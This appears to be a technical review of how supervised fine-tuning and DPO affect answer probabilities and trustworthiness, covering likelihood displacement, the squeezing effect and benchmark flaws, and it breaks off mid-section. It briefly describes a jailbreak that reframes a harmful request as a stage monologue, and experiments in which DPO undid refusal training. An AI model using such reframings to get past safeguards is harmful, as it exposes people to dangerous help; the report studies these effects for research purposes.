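# Combining supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to make language models more trustworthy

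## Two kinds of fine-tuning and three measures of trustworthiness

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two ways of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. SFT uses examples of good answers and makes each token in them more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Developers commonly run SFT first and preference optimisation second, hoping to make the model both more helpful and more trustworthy. Studies define trustworthiness differently. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measures toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. In this report, trustworthiness means truthfulness, safety and robustness.

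### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36.

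Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about 0.00003, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers. Because long answers nearly always have lower probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality, comparing one answer's probability before and after training is usually more informative than comparing two different answers.

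In pretraining, developers fit these token predictions to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that meets "What is the capital of France?" and carries on with the same question about Germany and Italy. SFT cures this with examples of prompts and good answers. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the one from pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count:

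$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the demonstrated answer, T is its length in tokens, y_t is its t-th token, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before that one. π_θ(…) is the probability under the model, whose adjustable parameters are θ. D is the dataset, and E is the average over it. Because of the minus sign, the loss is lower when the model gives the demonstrated answer a higher probability. The formula has no term for bad answers. For the three-token answer above, the loss is 1.02, and it would reach zero only if the model gave every token a probability of 1.

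### The DPO loss and where it comes from

Preference data add the bad answer. Each record holds a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. The most used method of learning from such records is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)]\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

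The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. Where no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by using SFT on the chosen answers first. Δ(y) is an answer's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin, Δ(y_c) − Δ(y_r), is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

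At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3, the margin becomes 5. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss drops to 0.47. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the chosen answer's own probability falls.

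The strength parameter β controls how far the model moves from its reference, with higher values keeping it closer. At β = 1, the same margin of 5 brings the loss below 0.01, so training does little to widen the margin further. At β = 0.1, training keeps widening the margin until it is many times larger. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments.

The derivation of DPO starts from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r_1 − r_2). Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the recorded human choices as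 probable as possible. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then has the language model write answers and adjusts it to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved. The optimal solution has a known form, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref), or βΔ(y), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, the prompt term cancels, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. DPO can therefore fit the language model directly to the recorded choices, without training a separate reward model or sampling answers during training.

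### InstructGPT and the two-stage pipeline

Running SFT before preference training became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the pretrained model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. They also ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair of answers in each ranking. The team then ran PPO on a further 31,000 prompts without human labels, adding a penalty at every token for departing from the SFT model.

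Each stage improved the contractors' ratings. They rated the PPO models highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and GPT-3 without one. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. This last comparison measures the combined effect of both stages, so a developer can't use it to work out what preference training adds to SFT.

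The gains in trustworthiness were uneven. Truthfulness on a public test rose a little for most versions, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of equal size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It also hedged on simple questions. The language model learns raters' preferences through the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging came from their instruction to raters to reward humility about uncertain facts.

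The training also made the models worse at some academic tasks, a loss that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing a small share of the original pretraining data into the reinforcement-learning stage. The whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data needed for pretraining.

Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models in separate domains and distilling them into one. SFT still comes first in these recipes, but some other methods combine an SFT term and a preference term in one loss. Smaller projects often cut training costs with LoRA (low-rank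 adaptation), which adds small matrices to the model and trains only those.

### What the three measures count

Most of the scores in this field are shares, and several have an easy route to a perfect result.

| Score | What it counts | A trivial way to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA accuracy | Questions on which the model picks the true answer | Exploit the style of the true answers |
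| Hallucination rate | Answers that contain invented or false claims | Never answer |
| Abstention rate | Questions the model declines to answer | None: neither high nor low is good in itself |
| Harmful-compliance rate | Harmful requests the model fulfils | Refuse everything |
| False-refusal rate | Harmless requests the model refuses | Refuse nothing |
| Out-of-distribution gap | Score on familiar prompts minus score on unfamiliar ones | Be equally bad at both |
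| Attack success rate | Attacks that obtain a harmful answer | Refuse everything |

### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so even "No comment" passes. For this reason, answers are also scored for informativeness. The best GPT-3 set-up was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

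Grading free text is slow, so many studies use a multiple-choice form. Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each listed answer and scored the share that fell on true ones. Others, including Li and colleagues, show the model four or five options and ask it to pick one. Accuracy is not comparable across these procedures, and the options themselves can give the answer away. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice form without access to the question. The benchmark's makers responded with a two-option version and report in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that models performed about the same on both, which suggests that older scores are probably sound.

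The two-option version also leaks clues to the true answer. In September 2026, *Judging by the cover* reported that a classifier using six surface features, such as length, hedging and an opening "No", picked the true answer 68.9% of the time with the question hidden. On a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, that fell to 52.2%, close to chance. The flaw matters more for fine-tuning than for most uses of the test, because training on cautious, hedged answers could plausibly raise the score by changing which style the model favours.

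"Hallucination rate" can refer to several quantities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied text or instructions. InstructGPT's 21% is a rate of unfaithful answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts as a hallucination any answer the model gives when it should have abstained. It also counts a correct abstention as accurate, which most tests do not.

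Whether training appears to make a model more truthful can depend on how abstentions are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give points for lucky guesses but none for "I don't know". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a training method that gave an open admission of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. Afterwards the model Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of 100 questions, that is roughly 18 right, 27 wrong and 55 declined. Before the training, the model rarely declined and got about 22 right and most of the rest wrong. The training therefore slightly reduced the number of correct answers but greatly reduced the number of false ones, which is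 why a truthfulness result needs to include the counts of right, wrong and declined answers.

### Safety

*XSTest* (2023) is a test suite that checks whether a model refuses harmless requests because they contain alarming words. For example, a model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may refuse to explain how to kill a process, which in computing means stopping a running program. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), *XSTest* pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe prompts. The safe prompts give a false-refusal rate and the unsafe prompts give a harmful-compliance rate. Each rate is of little use without the other, because a model can get a perfect false-refusal rate by never refusing, or a perfect harmful-compliance rate by always refusing.

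The scoring rules leave room for judgement. *XSTest* sorts responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes the two. If a user asks how to smash a piñata, advice to decorate it instead counts as a full refusal because it doesn't answer the question. Any direct attempt at an answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate. On harmful prompts, the same rule would count a useless answer as a dangerous one. Counting partial refusals as refusals can also change both rates, so a comparison of two training methods should score both methods by the same rule.

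### Robustness

An out-of-distribution test uses prompts unlike those in training. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the dataset's reference summary. The DPO model's win rate fell 25 percentage points, from about 61% on Reddit to 36% on news. The PPO model's fell 31 points, from 57% to 26%. Some of the drop may be due to stronger reference summaries in the news dataset. The news test also did not include a model trained with SFT alone.

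Attack success rate measures how often prompts designed to defeat the training succeed. A model might refuse to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, then explain it when asked for a stage monologue by a burglar. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attack. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once 63% of the time, and a paper could report either number as the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that many published rankings of models and attacks rest on comparing such different quantities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that small evaluations leave wide margins of error, especially when successes are rare.

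### Model judges

Many of these scores come from a model judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true, and it matched human verdicts 90–96% of the time for models outside its training data. But *CourtGuard* points to a weakness on safety tests, where an alarming word can mislead the judge as well as the model under test.

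A more awkward problem when comparing SFT with preference optimisation is that a judge's errors can favour one of them. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of people, testing each model's summaries against those of the same PPO model. People preferred the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time and the SFT model's 43%, a difference of 15 points. GPT-4, with the better of two prompts, gave 54% and 32%, a difference of 22 points. The human figure for SFT comes from only 122 respondents, so the exact size of the distortion is uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem with TruthfulQA, and they thank two of its creators for pointing out that its automatic scores overstated the PPO models' gains.

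## How each loss changes the probability of good and bad answers

SFT makes a good answer more probable, and often makes similar bad answers more probable too. DPO widens the gap between a good answer and a bad one, and often makes both less probable. Both effects follow from the gradients of the two losses. A gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

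### The two gradients

A language model computes its token probabilities in two stages. It first gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_w), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. SFT raises the log-probability of the demonstrated token y, and the derivative of that log-probability with respect to each score is

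$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-p_y & \text{if } v=y\\[2pt] -\,p_v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An SFT step therefore pushes the demonstrated token's score up and every other score down, each in proportion to its current probability. If the demonstrated token has probability 0.2 and a rival has 0.7, the pushes are +0.8 and −0.7. They shrink towards zero as the demonstrated token's probability approaches 1, so SFT slows down on answers that the model has already learned. Adding up the tokens gives the gradient for whole answers:

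$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

For DPO, let m be the margin. The derivative of the loss, −log σ(βm), with respect to m is −βσ(−βm). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the margin's gradient. If g_c and g_r are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities under the current model, the chain rule gives

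$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_c-g_r)\bigr]$$

The first term in the inner brackets is an SFT step on the chosen answer. The second is an SFT step on the rejected answer with the sign reversed, so it lowers that answer's probability.

The factor βσ(−βm) sets the weight of each pair and is the same for both answers. The weight starts at β/2, so with β = 0.1 it falls from 0.05 to 0.038 at a margin of 5 and to less than 0.001 at a margin of 50. The pairs that the model has not yet separated therefore influence training most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could cause the model's text to degenerate.

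### A worked example

Take one question with a correct answer A, which the model gives with probability 0.03, and a plausible falsehood B, with probability 0.05. All other text, C, has the remaining 0.92. A and B deal with the same topic in the same style, so their scores share a feature u:

$$z_A=u+a,\qquad z_B=u+b,\qquad z_C=c$$

Training can change u, a, b and c. For an SFT step on A, the derivative of log p_A is 0.92 for u, 0.97 for a, −0.05 for b and −0.92 for c. A step of size one would change A's score by 0.92 + 0.97 = 1.89, B's by 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 and C's by −0.92. The change in an answer's log-probability is the change in its score minus the probability-weighted average change over all the answers. That average is −0.75, so A's log-probability rises by 2.64 and B's by 1.62.

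For DPO with A chosen and B rejected, the margin depends on z_A − z_B, which equals a − b because the shared feature cancels. The step raises a by 1, lowers b by 1 and leaves u and c unchanged.

| Change in log-probability per unit of step size | A (correct) | B (falsehood) | C (all other text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | +2.64 | +1.62 | −0.17 |
| DPO with A over B, before the factor β/2 | +1.02 | −0.98 | +0.02 |

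These are rates for small steps. An SFT step of 0.1 takes A from 3% to about 3.9% and B from 5% to about 5.9%. SFT pushes B's own parameter down by only 0.05, because B is already improbable, and the shared feature's upward push of 0.92 outweighs this.

Part of B's gain comes from treating all other text as a single outcome. If the 92% were instead spread over very many improbable answers, B would gain 0.77 with the shared feature and lose 0.08 without it.

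With more SFT on A, taken in small gradient steps, the probability of the falsehood B peaks at roughly 16% when A reaches about 40%, then falls as A continues to rise. A developer who stopped training early would leave the falsehood three times as probable as it was at the start.

The example also suggests why developers run SFT before DPO. At the start, the model rarely gives either answer. The SFT step takes probability from C, while the DPO step hardly affects C. A preference pair compares two answers but gives no direct signal that answers of this general kind are better than the rest of what the model might write.

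### Bad answers during SFT

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured the same rise in a real model. They fine-tuned the language model OPT-350M on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. They did not train it on the rejected answers, but recorded the log-probabilities of those answers throughout. Both kinds of answer became more probable together, and the rejected ones were sometimes more probable than the chosen ones.

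Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the probability of rejected answers during SFT to the lack of any penalty for them in the loss. They are right that the loss has no such term, but the softmax still lowers the probability of every token that competes with the demonstrated one. This effect is too weak to stop rejected answers from becoming more likely, because much of what the model learns at this stage is to write like an assistant in a dialogue, and the rejected answers are also written that way.

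Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, followed the process for longer and with more kinds of text. They trained models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. As training went on, they recorded the log-probabilities of several alternative answers to 500 of the prompts, including the rejected answer, paraphrases of the chosen one, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

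The probability of the chosen answer rose throughout SFT. The probabilities of the rejected answer and the paraphrases rose slightly at first and then fell, as B's does in the worked example. The probability of random strings of words fell from the beginning, presumably because they share too little with the chosen answer to be raised along with it.

Their explanation divides the effect of one training step into three factors. The first depends on the loss and gives the direction and strength of the push, which for SFT is the difference between the model's probabilities and the demonstrated token. The second measures how similar two pieces of text are to the model, meaning how much a parameter change that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. The third accounts for the constraint that probabilities must sum to one. Early in SFT, the push is strong and raises the probability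 of similar answers along with the chosen one. Later the push weakens, and competition for probability has the larger effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this decomposition to study needless refusals, where training on one prompt can change the reply to another.

The probability of one kind of bad answer, the chosen answer to a different training question, kept rising instead of falling back. Training directly raises that answer's probability for its own question, and some of the increase carries over to other questions. Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that this is one reason SFT can strengthen hallucinations in which the model answers one question with facts or phrases from another. The measurement fits that hypothesis, but a rise in the log-probability of a very improbable answer does not show that the model will produce it.

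### Where each loss can end

The two losses also allow different final states, as Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. If the SFT loss reaches zero, the demonstrated answer has probability 1, so every other answer has probability 0. If the DPO loss approaches zero, the rejected answer's probability approaches 0, but the chosen answer's probability need not approach 1.

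Their counterexample has three possible answers and a single preference pair, with the first answer chosen over the second:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Answer outside the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO model in the middle row has a perfect loss but gives the chosen answer less often than before. Nearly all the probability lost by the chosen and rejected answers has moved to an answer that the data don't cover.

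The theorem describes outcomes that the losses permit, but training may not reach them. If each of the three answers had its own independent score, gradient steps on the DPO loss would raise the chosen answer's probability from 0.3 towards 1 and never reach the middle row. The chosen answer's probability can fall only if the answers interact through shared parameters, as they do in a language model. The SFT half of the theorem also assumes one demonstrated answer per prompt. If the data contain several good answers to the same prompt, SFT can at best reproduce their proportions, and its loss stays above zero.

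The fall also occurs in practice. Yin and colleagues trained three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on pairs of programs. SFT steadily raised the chosen program's log-probability. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of all the programs they tracked, and lowered those of the rejected programs most. The chosen programs' log-probabilities also fell when DPO came after SFT.

They argue that the outcome depends on the task. If the chosen program is correct and correctness is all that matters, moving probability to other programs can't improve the result. If the aim is speed, a faster program than the chosen one may exist, and DPO allows probability to move to it. A factual question with one right answer is closer to the first case.

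### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss goes down. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Researchers had previously blamed limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. To rule these out, the team used single prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs.

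| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other spellings of "sure" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; other spellings of "no" |

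The first row is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar words made a word with the opposite meaning more probable.

This happens because of how the model computes its scores. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary also has a vector. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

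A one-dimensional sketch shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Suppose the vectors measure only agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Subtracting Never from No gives +1, which is the direction of Yes. A unit step in that direction changes the scores of Yes, No and Never by +1, −1 and −2, so No gains on Never, as the loss requires. If the starting probabilities are 0.90 for No and 0.05 for each of the others, the log-probability of No falls by 0.05 and that of Yes rises by 1.95. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which favours No, but the sketch leaves this out. In real models the vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found that the difference between two similar tokens often points largely away from the chosen one.

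For longer answers, their analysis predicts more displacement when the model's hidden states for the two answers are similar. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,\,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

Here H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. The team sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the fall. However, the score partly depends on length, because longer rejected answers tend to raise it.

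### When safety training makes refusals rarer

The same team showed how displacement can affect safety. They tried to train two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the team treated refusals as preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

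After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If every non-refusal counts as compliance, Llama's harmful-compliance rate rose from about 26% to 67%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training data contained nothing about being helpful, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the drop in refusals.

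The likely reason is that the models already refused so often. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another. As in the case of No and Never, probability shifted to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did similar damage.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many models caused no displacement.

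This is strong evidence that displacement can undo safety training, but weaker evidence about how often it does, because the experiments used only two models and mostly choices between near-identical answers. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, so displacement is probably often benign there. A developer who looks only at the margin could not tell harmful displacement from benign displacement, because the margin grows in both cases.

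### The effect of starting from an SFT model

One explanation makes some loss of probability a consequence of the usual order of stages. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the average change in log-probability over answers that the reference model itself would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]=-\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\bigr)$$

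The KL divergence between the reference model and the model being trained is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Once DPO changes the model, the reference model's own answers must therefore lose log-probability on average. Developers often make the reference model by SFT on the chosen answers, which makes those answers typical of its output. By this argument, their log-probability should fall too.

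In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO when SFT came first, while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the log-probability of the chosen summaries stayed above its starting value.

The identity constrains only the average change in log-probability, so a single answer can still become much more likely. If DPO continues in the worked example until the margin is 5, A's log-probability rises by 2.25, taking its probability from 3% to 28%, while B's log-probability falls by 2.75 and C's by 0.25. The average change, weighted by the starting probabilities, is −0.30, as the identity requires. The chosen answer's probability has to fall only to the extent that the answer already makes up most of what the reference model writes.

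SFT can't be the only cause either. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in pretrained models that had not gone through an SFT stage.

### The pull of the rejected answer

Another explanation is that the chosen answer's log-probability can rise only to zero, while the rejected answer's can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, whatever the chosen answer's probability is.

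A large margin has to come mostly from lowering the rejected answer's probability, because the chosen answer's probability cannot exceed 100%. If the chosen answer starts at 40%, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.92. A margin of 5 therefore requires the rejected answer's log-probability to fall by at least 4.08, which would take its probability from 10% to below 0.2%.

Some papers go further and claim that the gradient on the rejected answer grows out of control. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities:

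$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_r)}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_c)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)}$$

This ratio grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely. In the worked example at a margin of 5, the chosen answer has a probability of 28% and the rejected answer 0.3%, so the rejected answer's derivative is 89 times as large as the chosen answer's. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) conclude in *InfoPO* that the parameter updates become extremely large as the rejected answer's probability nears zero. They argue that this also lowers the chosen answer's probability, because the two answers share tokens.

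The ratio is correct, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, because training changes the scores, and changing the score of a very improbable token barely changes its probability after the softmax. This small effect cancels the large derivative of the log-probability with respect to the probability p. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the token's own score is therefore 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The DPO gradient gives the log-probabilities of both answers the same weight, which shrinks as the margin grows.

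A smaller imbalance remains. A chosen token with probability 0.9 receives an upward push of 0.1, while a rejected token with probability 0.01 receives a downward push of 0.99. After SFT on the chosen answers, many of their tokens will have high probability, so the downward push can dominate without exploding.

Yan and colleagues also observed the whole sequence in a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible answers. Chosen and rejected answers began with a probability of 12% each, and two answers never appeared in the preference data. During DPO, the chosen answers first became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the chosen answers also became less likely, and the probability they lost went to the two unseen answers. The chosen answer doesn't decline in the worked example because there is only one prompt and the scores of A and B can move freely, whereas all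 the prompts in the network share the same parameters.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found that during DPO every answer they tracked became less probable, including paraphrases of the chosen answer. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which reducing the probability of an already improbable option moves probability to the option that was already most probable, and can also take it from the options in between.

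The effect follows from the softmax derivative with its signs reversed. Suppose a model assigns next-token probabilities of 80% to T, 15% to M and 5% to R, and training pushes R down. R's score falls by 0.95 per unit of step size, while the other scores rise by their own probabilities, 0.80 for T and 0.15 for M. After a step of one unit, T has 90.2%, M has 8.8% and R has 1.0%. T has gained about ten percentage points, about four from R and six from M, which the training did not target.

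For a simple classifier whose input features stay fixed, Ren and Sutherland prove that the token training pushes down always loses probability and that the most probable other token always gains some. They also find that the squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options and when the rejected option is very improbable. Both conditions are common in DPO after SFT, especially when another model or a person wrote the rejected answers.

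DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which can cancel the squeeze. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the pushes on all the other tokens cancel exactly, which is why C hardly moved in the worked example. After the two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text. DPO then pushes the rejected answer's tokens down in places where it pushes no chosen token up, and shared parameters can spread the effect to other text.

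To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position in each chosen answer. Over eight passes through the data with DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63, while SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves from −130 to −90. DPO had concentrated much more probability on the model's top-ranked next token, which was not necessarily the token in the chosen answer. They suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

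Two further results support the explanation. More SFT before DPO made the probability of the other answers fall faster, as expected if SFT concentrates the distribution and makes rejected answers less probable. When the team ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers, so that DPO would not have to push down improbable text, the probability of all other answers fell more slowly.

Using Qwen1.5-1.8B and Anthropic's preference data, they compared answers from this procedure with those from the usual one. Before DPO, the modified model won about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The win rates fell to 67% and 54% after six passes. The method relies on the rejected answers being reasonable replies, as many in these datasets are. If they contain dangerous instructions, SFT on them would teach the model to produce text that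 DPO then has to train it to avoid.

The squeezing effect and the CHES analysis suggest that different kinds of pair cause problems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have low probability under the model. It argues that DPO's weight on each pair often doesn't reduce their gradient enough. Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in pairs whose answers were too similar. Using more probable rejected answers may reduce the squeezing effect, but it can also make them more similar to the chosen answers. Displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, where the model being trained had written both answers, so neither was likely to have very low probability.

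The tests so far have also used fairly small models. The experiments on the squeezing effect and related analyses used models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (Ren, 2025, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*), and the displacement experiments used models with up to 8 billion. It is still unclear how the two mechanisms compare in much larger models.

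## Whether contrastive training makes a model better at telling good answers from bad

DPO is a form of contrastive training because it learns from the difference between a good answer and a bad one. This could make a model better at telling the two apart in several senses. The model might give the better of two supplied answers a higher probability, write good answers more reliably, or have hidden states that differ more between harmful and harmless prompts. DPO's clearest advantage over SFT is in scoring supplied answers, although part of that advantage comes from how researchers measured it.

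### Scoring supplied answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They wanted a model to score answers to legal questions by how well the retrieved documents supported them. Four language models answered 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using sets of ten passages. Some sets lacked the passage needed for the answer. A judge model labelled the answers, and the team turned the labels into preference pairs. When the needed passage was present, the pairs ranked a supported, correct and complete answer above a worse answer or an abstention. When it was missing, they ranked an abstention above any attempt to answer.

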